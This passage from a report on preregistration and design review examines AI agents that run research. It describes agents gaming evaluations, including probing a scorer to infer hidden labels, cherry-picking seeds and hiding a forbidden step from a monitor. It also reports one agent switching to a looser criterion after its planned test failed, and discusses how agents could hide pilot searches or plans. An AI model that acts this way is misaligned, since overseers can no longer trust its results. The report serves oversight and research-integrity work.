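That is encouraging but weak evidence. Brodeur and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and found no such difference at the 10% threshold. Articles with a plan also did not do significantly better than articles with no registration. Careful researchers may be more likely to write plans, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not carry over if journals made plans compulsory.

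The evidence from psychology is less encouraging. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had neither a lower share of positive results nor smaller effects. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024. Among the articles that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45.5% of preregistered studies and 56.7% of the rest. The difference is in the expected direction, but Bennett, Blake and colleagues rate its size as negligible.

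One likely reason for these small effects is that researchers often do not follow their plans. Of the 134 preregistered sports science articles with a hypothesis, 93 had registered either a different hypothesis or none. In economics, about a third of the estimates in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not describe.

Claesen and colleagues compared 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* with their plans, item by item. In 24 of them, the article departed from the plan in at least one way that it did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the exclusions (12). Later reviews found similar problems. *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, which covers 300 studies, reports that plans often lack detail and that undisclosed deviations are frequent. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism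 research journals*, only 28% of the papers checked had followed their plan or disclosed every change.

Many deviations are harmless. One team in the *Psychological Science* sample mistakenly recruited 81 children instead of 80, and reported it. But readers can judge whether a deviation is harmless only if someone has disclosed or found it.

### Planned and executed specifications

AI agents also depart from their plans, some more than others. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's plans implied an average of 20.3 specifications per run, but it ran 52.9, and every run exceeded its plan. Codex stayed close to its plans on average, planning 18.6 specifications and running 17.9, but individual runs ranged from 2 to 58. Human teams planned about 10 and ran 1.8 times as many as planned.

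These figures probably exaggerate how far Claude Code departed from its plans. The researchers counted planned specifications by multiplying the number of outcomes by the number of immigration measures, which leaves out any planned robustness checks. For example, 90% of Claude Code's plans included repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time.

Extra analyses do no harm if the agent reports them as extras, but they become a problem when the conclusion rests on one of them. In one run where Claude Code was instructed to find support for the hypothesis, its main specification was a test on a composite index. That test was not significant, and the agent instead based its verdict on a looser count of favorable results. An overseer could catch this switch by comparing the plan with the conclusion.

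### The private pilot

Comparing the plan with the study won't reveal a search the agent ran before writing the plan. Suppose the tutoring program has no effect and the agent already has the data. If it privately tests 20 independent outcomes, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. It can then register that outcome and follow the plan exactly.

Running the registered test on the same data only reproduces the p-value the agent has already seen. The false-positive rate is therefore still about 64%, even though the report contains one hypothesis, one test and no deviations.

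New data would solve the problem. If 1,000 agents each searched the old data on a useless program this way, about 642 would find a significant outcome and register it, and all 642 would then confirm it on the same data. If they had to run the registered test on new students instead, each test would have the usual 5% chance of a false positive, so only about 32 of the 642 would confirm their outcome.

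For experiments on AI models, Vaccaro proposes a partial remedy in which researchers disclose their pilot history, including how many versions they tried before registering one. Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about this, but when an agent does the research, the overseer can at least check its log. Wei and colleagues' system takes the largest of three counts: the tests listed in the plan, the tests logged in the agent's history, and the tests the code actually fitted. It then divides the significance threshold by that count. If the plan lists one test and the log shows 20, the result must reach p ≤ 0.05/20, or 0.0025. At that threshold, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent tests is about 4.9%.

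The correction fails if the agent searched in a session that the log does not cover. Fresh data, or data held back from the start, still protects the study in that case.

### Vague plans, spare plans and slanted designs

A vague plan is easier to follow than a precise one. In the economics articles, 74% of estimates matched a registered outcome when the registration was vague (such as "health outcomes") and 68% when it was specific (such as "incidence of cardiac arrest"). Claesen and colleagues did not count a deviation when an article differed from its plan only by being more specific, so a vague plan would also have scored well in their check. A report of "no deviations" therefore means little until the overseer knows how many different analyses the plan allowed. However, the evidence that precision reduces p-hacking is thin. Brodeur and colleagues found no clear link between specific registrations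 and fewer borderline significant results.

An agent could also register many precise plans and show the overseer only one. If 20 plans each test a useless program on a different independent outcome, the agent has the same 64% chance of getting at least one success to show, and the plan it shows will have a genuine time stamp. Committing to report every run can defend against this. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an evaluation of an autonomous research system, preregistered five runs. Its rules required the authors to report every run that started and barred them from excluding or repeating a run after seeing its result. But after three runs had finished, the authors amended the plan to count an earlier pilot as the first run. They disclosed the change and its timing, so readers can judge it. A data holder can go further by releasing the outcome data only once, for a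 single registered plan.

Preregistration also does not improve a bad design. An agent can register a comparison between students who accepted tutoring and students who refused it, measure both groups with the program's own quiz, and follow the plan exactly. It will probably still report a gain that the tutoring did not cause. Repeating the study would not help, because the new data would have the same bias.

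The benchmark that Wei and colleagues built shows how easily a flawed design can be accepted even when the plan is fixed in advance. It includes 150 deliberately flawed claims, each with such a plan. Four other methods of deciding which findings to report accepted 23% to 38% of these claims. They did worst, accepting 79% to 100%, when the two groups in a comparison came mostly from different scanning sites, so that a difference between scanners could be mistaken for a difference between people. The methods that relied on language models accepted these claims even though their input included the association between site and group.

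Wei's own system accepted at most 3% of the flawed claims, because fixed rules in its code check for site differences, small samples and other known problems. But the team designed the flaws to violate those rules, so the result does not show how the system would handle a flaw nobody anticipated. To find such a flaw, a person has to review the design itself, as peer reviewers do for a Registered Report.

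### The cost in flexibility

Many researchers object that a preregistered plan takes away useful flexibility. Brodeur and colleagues point out that participants may drop out in unexpected numbers, better data or methods may appear, and researchers may learn something during a trial that improves the analysis. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 54% of respondents who had never preregistered a study worried about low flexibility, and 45% feared that deviating from a plan would make their study less credible. Among those who had preregistered, 17% said this had happened to them. If an overseer counts every disclosed deviation against a study, researchers have a reason to hide later deviations.

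Vaccaro answers that preregistration allows exploration as long as the researcher labels it. If the tutoring agent notices a large gain among fifth graders, it can report the gain as an exploratory finding, and a new preregistered study can test it. A plan can also contain conditional rules, such as a different way of handling missing scores if more than 10% of students have none. An agent can easily write out many such branches, which would be tedious for a person.

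An exploratory finding still needs to be tested on new data. Wei and colleagues had a language model revise 215 claims that had failed their system's checks. The original claims kept their failing verdicts, and the system counted every revision as a further test. When the team tried revised analyses on fresh data, 17% passed, compared with 25% of claims that had passed the checks at the first attempt. Most findings from the original locked plans therefore did not pass on fresh data either.

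## Experiments in which an AI model is the instrument or the subject

In a growing number of studies, the data come from an AI model. Social scientists ask language models to label texts, for instance by marking which speeches favor lower taxes. Others give models surveys or economic games and treat them as simulated participants. Safety researchers test whether models lie, leak secrets or help with crimes. Preregistration offers less protection in all three cases, because an agent running the study can collect the data in minutes, look at them, and only then file its plan and collect them again.

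Fresh data also helps less than it would in the tutoring study. An agent that searches through twenty outcomes picks up chance patterns in one group of students that a new group is unlikely to share. But if the agent searches through twenty prompts, it may find a stable quirk of the model, in which case the winning prompt will keep giving the same result, even when a skeptic reruns the published code.

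Vaccaro cites Horton and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that they could see little benefit in preregistration when an experiment with an AI model costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the cost of recruiting people used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, and that cheap experiments need a substitute for that limit. Ordinary preregistration can't provide one if the agent can run the whole study before registering it.

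### The extra forks

Vaccaro's taxonomy lists 31 decision points in experiments on AI agents, from choosing the model to reporting the results. A hypothetical safety test illustrates the main ones. A bank asks an agent to find out whether a customer-service model gives private details to callers who fail an identity check. The agent writes 100 scenarios, and the model passes if it reveals private details in fewer than 5% of them.

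| Fork | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The dated version the bank plans to install | The version the developer currently offers |
| Prompt | The bank's full instructions, with its privacy rule | A one-line instruction to help callers |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, so the model nearly always picks the likeliest next word | Temperature 1, which leaves more to chance |
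| Number of runs | One conversation per scenario | Ten conversations per scenario, and a single leak fails it |
| Scoring method | A program searches for complete account numbers | A second AI model flags any private detail |

Both set-ups are defensible, but the model could easily pass under A and fail under B. Set-up A resembles the bank's planned use and is easy to repeat. Set-up B tests the model without the protective instructions, which the bank might later change, and it allows for fraudsters who call more than once.

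The number of runs can reverse the verdict by itself. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model has a 4% chance of leaking in any conversation. With one conversation per scenario, the agent should expect four leaks in 100 scenarios, which is a pass. With ten conversations per scenario, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 0.34$$

so about 34 scenarios fail. The model behaves identically in both cases. The 4% describes a single call, and the 34% describes a caller who tries ten times. If all the leaks came from four scenarios in which the model always leaks, both figures would be 4%, so the bank should ask for the results scenario by scenario.

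The scoring rule also has to cover unusable replies. Suppose 40 of 1,000 conversations contain a leak and another 250 stop at a length limit. If the agent counts the unfinished conversations as safe, the leak rate is 4%. If it excludes them, the rate is 5.3% and the model fails.

The table leaves out one more fork, the undisclosed pilot, in which an agent could try both set-ups privately and register only A. Vaccaro's registration template calls for the pilot history, the exact model version, the word-for-word prompt, the rule for refusals and, if an AI model does the scoring, that model's version and instructions.

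Vaccaro demonstrated the combined effect of such forks by testing simulated participants for anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary first number pull a later estimate toward it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two outlier rules gave 2,430 specifications. Some showed reverse anchoring, some showed none, and some showed effects well above the usual human range. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed humanlike anchoring and presented them as a robustness check. Some of the spread may reflect real differences in how susceptible the models are, but a reader who sees only three results can't tell how the other specifications came out.

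### Wrong conclusions from labeled text

In the largest test of these forks in text labeling, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science datasets with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on human labels and another on a model's labels, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion at the 0.05 threshold.

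The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. Random labels would have done so about 53% of the time. These averages give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. GPT-4o, one of the best models, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%.

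Accurate labels didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure but still gave the wrong answer for half the hypotheses. A few labeling errors can create a false difference between two parties if most of the errors are in the labels for one party's manifestos.

Those risks apply to a researcher who picks a reasonable model and prompt without seeking a particular answer. A researcher who wants a particular answer can try many combinations of model and prompt and choose one that gives it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one of the 90 or more combinations produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%.

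Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as the truth, although a regression on human labels is itself only an estimate. If that regression gives p = 0.06 and the same regression on the model's labels gives p = 0.04, the comparison counts as an error. The error rate approached 70% near the significance threshold, but it remained substantial far from it. The team had also removed texts on which the human labelers disagreed, so ordinary data would probably be harder for the models to label.

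The simplest safeguard was to have people label 100 texts and use only those labels. That kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives to the intended level but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. An overseer should at least ask for a random set of human-labeled texts and be wary of a null result that depends on a correction.

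The models in that study are now old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes, but work from 2026 suggests that the choice of model and prompt still matters. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found widespread disagreement even among frontier models, so the choice of model affects which errors enter a study. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the model Mistral labeled 37.1% of the texts in a dataset on abortion as "against" when the prompt stressed safety and 53.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Changing the prompt turned a minority into a majority, and both shares were below the 67.5% in the reference labels.

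Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, found that the choice of labeling method could reverse the sign of a regression result. They recommend running each model repeatedly, combining several open models and then correcting the result against human labels. The last step is essential because repeating runs and combining models make an estimate more stable but don't remove a systematic bias, such as a model giving the same wrong answer on every run.

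### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to restore the missing "before". The protocol has four steps:

1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register the complete procedure, together with a set of eligible future models.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
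4. Run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

Researchers can't tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. The protocol also relies on the empirical assumption that a prompt that exploits one model's quirks will often fail on the next model.

The definition of "eligible" needs to be precise, or the choice of model becomes one more decision that can bias the result. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits that an outsider can check, such as a price, a minimum benchmark score and a maximum share of unusable replies. The plan should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family.

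The researchers tested the protocol on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI reviews was presumably zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. No one had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

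The team ran 20 models from four companies with 11 configurations. Some used neutral prompts, some hinted at the desired answer, and others changed the temperature or presented ten items at once. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. The team then checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model to come out.

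| | Reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |

The team simulated a devious researcher who, instead of picking a configuration at random, registered either the strongest hack on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of these hacks still failed to carry over. When the models all came from one company, at least 50% failed, though some of those comparisons rested on very few cases.

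Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

The food-diary results, which include six of those seven cases, are weaker evidence than they appear. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of 184 usable combinations (24%) reached 53%. After a successful hack, the rate on the next model was almost the same, at 27%. Only two of the 184 reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues equate with p < 0.05. Many of these "hacks" were probably chance fluctuations, which would seldom recur on another model anyway.

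The reviews are a better test. There, 12% of usable combinations were hacks, but the rate after a successful hack was 26%, which suggests that some configurations had a systematic effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled none of the reviews as AI-written when it saw them one at a time, and 13% when it saw ten at once. The ten-at-once format also produced hacks on the two models released just before Sonnet 4.6, one from Google and one from Anthropic. The protocol still stopped 17 of 23, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 88%.

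A protocol could also stop hacks by preventing any effect from being detected, including real ones. To check for this, the team resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as a repeat on the same model did.

Waiting for a better model isn't enough, because an agent can search for a new hack once the model is out. Four of the six models that came out after the registration still had at least one configuration that worked. As with ordinary preregistration, an agent could also register several plans and show only the one that succeeds. If each of five hacks has an independent 27% chance of carrying over to a new model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.73<sup>5</sup>, or 79%. Public registries help because an overseer can look for the other plans.

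Biases that models share are a more basic problem. If all current models get the sign of a relationship wrong, the next one will probably repeat the error, and registration will make the wrong result look more trustworthy. The protocol removes the advantage of searching through configurations, but someone still has to compare the model's labels with human ones.

A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model from any of the four companies. The wait could be longer for a study limited to one company. Anthropic's eligible models, for example, came out 13 to 72 days apart.

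For many safety tests, though, a result for the next model is no substitute, because the bank needs to know about the model it plans to install. The bank can instead fix the scenarios, prompts and scoring before the developer gives anyone access to that model. If the model is already available, the bank can have someone other than the agent write new scenarios after the agent has locked its procedure. It can also require results from both set-ups, so that the agent can't choose between them afterwards.

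### Agents that do alignment research

AI companies now use agents for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the method and try again, openly and deliberately searching through possible design choices. Overseers have to judge how much of the final score would carry over to settings outside the benchmark.

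Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000.

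The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspace and scored submissions on a separate server, but the agents could submit as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. This built selective reporting into the method, even though every score was real. Agents also worked out some of the hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score changed. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and a limit on submissions helped only when it was very strict.

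Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of task. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team applied one of the agents' methods, which had originally scored 0.78, to Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the range of noise. An overseer who had seen only the 0.97 score would have expected a much larger gain. The team suspects that it adapted the method poorly.

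An August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), added stronger checks. It had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception and flattery. Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the text before any result came in. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data, and another compared the code with the paper. The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to one further benchmark.

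For all ten behaviors, the method with the best score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. This matters because the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per behavior, and the best of 221 noisy scores will usually be too high. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it no longer gave an independent estimate of how well the chosen methods worked. The improvements held up when they tested those methods with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

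Of the 1,601 monitored runs, the researchers excluded 2.4% for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others had built training data to imitate the benchmark or hidden a forbidden step from the monitor. The true rate could be higher, because the monitors ran on the same model as the agents and may have shared their blind spots.

The comparison with people also depends on the experiment's design. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents could revise theirs for up to 48 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner treat the result as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks and refine what the agents find.

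One decision rule affected how Anthropic described the outcome. The system rejected a method as damaging to a model's general abilities only if the model's 95% confidence interval on an ability test fell entirely below the original model's. A method that caused a small loss could therefore pass, especially if the test was short. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities". The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, has a narrower title and describes the methods as "largely preserving" those abilities, which is the most the rule can support.

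## Registered Reports and review of the design before data

The automated alignment experiments used a rule that could miss a small loss of ability in a model, and committing to that rule in advance would not have made it stricter. To catch such a weakness, someone has to review the design while it can still change. Academic journals do this with Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess a study's design and the journal accepts the article in principle before the researchers collect data.

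### The two stages, for people and for agents

*The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes a two-stage review. At Stage 1, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, with any pilot data, and reviewers can demand changes. If the design passes, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results in line with the evidence. At Stage 2, reviewers read the finished paper and check whether the researchers kept to the plan and whether the conclusions follow. They may not raise new objections to the methods, because by then they know the results and might object only when the results are unwelcome. More than 300 journals have adopted the format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, and any change after acceptance must be minor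 and needs the editor's approval.

An overseer can put an agent through the same steps:

1. The agent writes a design without access to the outcome data.
2. Reviewers who do not know the results approve the design, change it or reject it.
3. The data holder releases the outcomes, or the laboratory gives the agent time on its equipment, for the approved design only.
4. The reviewers compare the finished study with the approved design.

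The third step has a precedent in partnerships where a journal and a funder review a proposal together, then accept it for publication and fund it at the same time. The format also works for laboratory research. In the project behind *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, reviewers at the journal *eLife* assessed the plan for every replication before the experiments began.

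Neither the agent nor the reviewers may have seen the results when the design is reviewed. Some journals offer "results-blind" review, in which the authors already have their results but the reviewers haven't seen them. Chambers and Tzavella point out that this does not prevent p-hacking and comes too late for reviewers to improve the design. Stage 1 review has the same weaknesses if the agent has already seen the data. This can happen even when researchers take registration seriously. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports on studies that an agent running Claude models designed, ran and wrote up under one researcher's direction. The project registered one analysis a day after computing its result, in a document that gave the opposite order. The researcher disclosed this and withdrew the document. Reviewers should therefore ask the data holder, not the agent, when the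 agent first had access. In the tutoring study, district staff may already have seen the year-end averages, so the reviewers should come from outside the district.

A journal's promise to publish whatever the result removes a researcher's career reason for wanting a particular one. An agent has no career, but its operator can withhold an unwelcome report or order another run. The operator can make an equivalent promise to hand over the report of every approved study. The overseer can also commit in advance to a response for each possible result. The *Journal of Consumer Research*, or JCR (2026), similarly requires authors to explain in advance how they will turn results into conclusions.

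Overseers should not copy the journals' rule on flaws discovered late. If a reviewer notices at Stage 2 a flaw that everyone missed at Stage 1, the journal will normally still publish, and at most ask the authors to discuss it. That rule protects unwelcome results from late objections. But an overseer has to decide whether to believe the result, and an unfair comparison is a reason to doubt it no matter when someone notices the problem.

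### Evidence from human research

Ordinary psychology articles almost always confirm their hypotheses. Scheel and colleagues (2021) recorded whether the first hypothesis was supported in each of 152 ordinary articles and 71 Registered Reports. Chambers and Tzavella report that the results did not support it in 4% of the ordinary articles, compared with 56% of the Registered Reports.

The 52-point gap may reflect more than the effect of the format, because nobody assigned the studies to one format or the other. Chambers, who chairs a committee that supports Registered Reports, and Tzavella suggest two other explanations. Researchers who know that a journal will publish any result may test riskier hypotheses, and those who choose the format may already be unusually careful. Replications could also contribute, since only about half of the hypotheses in published Registered Reports come from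 original studies and researchers may prefer to repeat findings they already doubt.

The 4% figure is suspiciously low even without a comparison. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. If every hypothesis in the ordinary articles were true and every study had 90% power, a tenth of the studies would still fail to find support. A 4% failure rate would require 96% power even if every hypothesis were true. It is far more likely that unsupportive results went unpublished or that authors reworked them. Registered Reports prevent both, though the comparison can't show how much of the gap this explains.

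A poor study can also find nothing, so a high share of null results doesn't show that the designs were good. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) assessed quality more directly by having 353 researchers rate 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison articles. Half of the comparison articles had the same lead authors as the Registered Reports, and half were on similar topics in the same journals. The raters scored the question and methods before they read the results. Registered Reports had the higher average on all 19 criteria, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). The differences were large for the rigor of the methods and analysis, and slight for novelty.

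The Center promotes the format and employed both lead authors, but the study's design addresses some of the obvious objections. Comparing articles by the same author removes part of the difference between careful and careless researchers, though an author may still save the best-planned project for a Registered Report. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and want a randomized trial. Several journals are now running such trials for a related format in the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*. A review of the psychology literature, SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), still found the evidence limited and suggested that the benefits may depend on the quality of the reviewing.

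Approval also doesn't guarantee that researchers follow the plan. Peter Clayson's team checked 92 published brain-recording studies that were either preregistered or Registered Reports, and only 15 had followed their plans completely, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. The figure combines both kinds of study, so it doesn't show how well Stage 2 review works.

### What sound-looking drug trials can hide

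Trials of antipsychotic drugs show the kind of bias a design reviewer has to catch. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of trials that directly compared newer antipsychotics. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them. Two physicians read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials with the drug names and doses masked, and judged that 27 favored the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer sponsored them.

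These were randomized trials, many of them with high methodological standards. Heres and colleagues looked for design features that could have helped the sponsor, and found many in the doses. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement side effects with no added benefit. Its manufacturer ran trials at 2 to 6 mg. Competitors consistently used higher doses of it, and some trials allowed 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose.

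Trials of clozapine often used average doses below 400 mg a day, even in patients whom other drugs had not helped and for whom 600 mg or more had worked. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which later covered 78 studies, found clozapine superior to risperidone at doses above 400 mg. A limit on the dose could therefore have determined which drug appeared more effective. Olanzapine was superior to four other drugs in the same analysis, so a result that favors the sponsor may still be correct.

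The choice of patients could also bias a trial. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs came to trial, and investigators seldom reported whether they had excluded patients who had already failed to respond to it. Including such patients would make risperidone look worse. Some trials used a lenient rule that counted a new drug as "no worse" if it achieved just over 60% of its rival's effect. The choice of outcome can also favor one drug. If a company's drug is known to cause little weight gain, a trial comparing its effect on weight with that of a drug known to cause a lot will predictably favor the company's drug.

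Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative. The people who looked for biases knew who had sponsored each trial, and nobody reran a trial with the suspected fault removed. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric trials of identical sets of drugs and found that a drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Observable trial characteristics did not explain the difference, but publication bias was an important factor. Correcting the doses during review may therefore leave much of the sponsor's advantage in place, and the promise to report every approved study could matter more than any single correction.

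### Questions for the reviewer

Four questions cover most of these problems.

| Question | Warning sign in a drug trial | Warning sign in the tutoring study |
|---|---|---|
| Could this design have refuted the hypothesis? | A drug with 60% of its rival's effect counts as "no worse" | A gain in any one of three subjects counts as success |
| Is the comparison fair? | The protocol caps the rival drug below its best dose | The comparison students get no extra teaching time |
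| Whom does the design leave out? | A long-term trial continues only with patients who responded early | The analysis drops students who missed the final test |
| What would a rival have measured? | The report omits weight gain, a known side effect of the sponsor's drug | The outcome is the program's own quiz |

The last question is the hardest to answer by reasoning alone, and Heres and colleagues suggest asking an actual rival. A sponsor could ask the competing manufacturer to propose the dose and schedule for its own drug, or bring in outside experts and name them in the report. With AI agents, the overseer can give a second agent the opposite belief about tutoring, ask which design it would choose, and have the first agent justify each difference. A person should judge the objections, because a model told to be critical will also criticize sound work. Running both designs is a separate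 and more expensive check.

Chambers and Tzavella also advise reviewers to ask for positive controls, which are tests that should give a known result if the measurements work. In the tutoring study, for example, fifth graders should outscore fourth graders on the state examination's common scale. If the data don't show that difference, a finding of "no effect of tutoring" is very weak evidence that tutoring doesn't work.

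### A design built to find nothing

A power calculation shows how easily an attendance check on only forty students can miss a real harm. Suppose that tutoring lowers attendance in other classes by 0.4 standard deviations, and that the agent plans to compare 20 tutored students with 20 others. In units of one standard deviation, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20}} \approx 0.32$$

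The difference is significant at the 0.05 level only if it is at least about twice the standard error, or 0.64. The true difference is 0.4, so the study detects it only when the sample overestimates it by more than half, which happens about 23% of the time. The other 77% of the time, the agent can report "no significant effect on attendance" with every number correct. Three independent studies of this size would all miss the harm nearly half the time, and a report citing their null results would look thorough.

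With 100 students per group, the difference needs to reach only 0.28, and power rises to about 80%. Some journals require 90% power for a Registered Report, which would take about 130 students per group here.

A plan's stated "80% power" depends on the effect the agent assumes, so the reviewer can't rely on the figure alone. Twenty students per group give about 80% power if the true effect is 0.9 standard deviations. Chambers and Tzavella tell reviewers to check that the expected effect is realistic and well justified. For a possible harm, it is safer to base the power calculation on the smallest effect that would matter to the district.

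The plan should also state what the agent may conclude from a null result. If the two groups of 20 have identical attendance, the 95% confidence interval still runs from −0.64 to 0.64, so the data are compatible with a larger harm than the real one. With 100 per group, the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.28 and excludes a harm of 0.4. Before concluding "no harm", the agent should have to show that the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter.

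### What current agents check for themselves

Developers have automated running experiments much more thoroughly than criticizing their designs. In their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues conclude that research agents usually check that a hypothesis is well formed, that the experiment finished and that it produced a score. The agents rarely check whether something else could explain the result, whether the study had enough power, or how many other tests they tried and discarded. For example, an agent may change a method, a dataset and a setting at once, then credit the whole improvement to its new method. Ding and colleagues found almost no independent checks for this problem.

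That conclusion comes from their reading of the literature, and they did not count how many systems perform each check. They did count disclosure, and found that the developers of 16 of the 24 systems stated how they select the results they report. This figure is approximate because a second coder, who labeled ten systems from their abstracts, agreed with the first on this point only 60% of the time. A stated selection policy can also be biased.

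### Too many designs for human reviewers

Stage 1 review typically delays a study by several months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, journals tried to shorten the first round to seven days, and nearly 900 scientists joined a network whose members agreed to review designs within 24 to 48 hours. Even a seven-day round is slow compared with an AI agent, which can write another hundred designs in that time.

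Reviewers can save effort by approving a common design for a whole family of similar studies, or by reviewing a random sample of designs. If 10 of an agent's 50 designs are slanted, a random sample of 10 will include at least one of them 92% of the time. Sampling is a good way to find out whether the agent is reliable, but it leaves most of the slanted designs unread, so any study that will decide something important needs its own review. Chambers and Tzavella also propose "rolling" acceptance for fields where each experiment determines the next. Reviewers would follow the project and approve each new step, which would suit an agent that runs experiments in sequence.

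AI reviewers are fast enough to keep up with AI agents. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed every report that the Claude agent produced. On one day it refused five reports, and the agent needed 31 further rounds to get them through. The reviews exposed mistakes, including a misread data file and a case that the analysis had wrongly excluded. But those mistakes had right answers, and the reviewer was reading finished reports. A reviewer would find it harder to object to a defensible comparison group in a study that hasn't been run yet. Repeated rounds also let an agent learn what a reviewer will accept, so the overseer should see the rejected versions as well as the final one.

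Evidence that models can find design flaws is still limited. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), every model tested noticed that a gesture-recognition study had probably trained and tested its system on the same people. The paper suggests that the flaw was not subtle, since all the models found it. *Tampered ML* (2026) sets a harder test by inserting a realistic flaw into an experiment design from a published paper and asking whether a model notices. Human reviewers compare the original and altered designs to confirm that the flaw matters. An overseer can test any reviewer, human or AI, in the same way by mixing a few altered designs in with the others and counting how many the reviewer catches.

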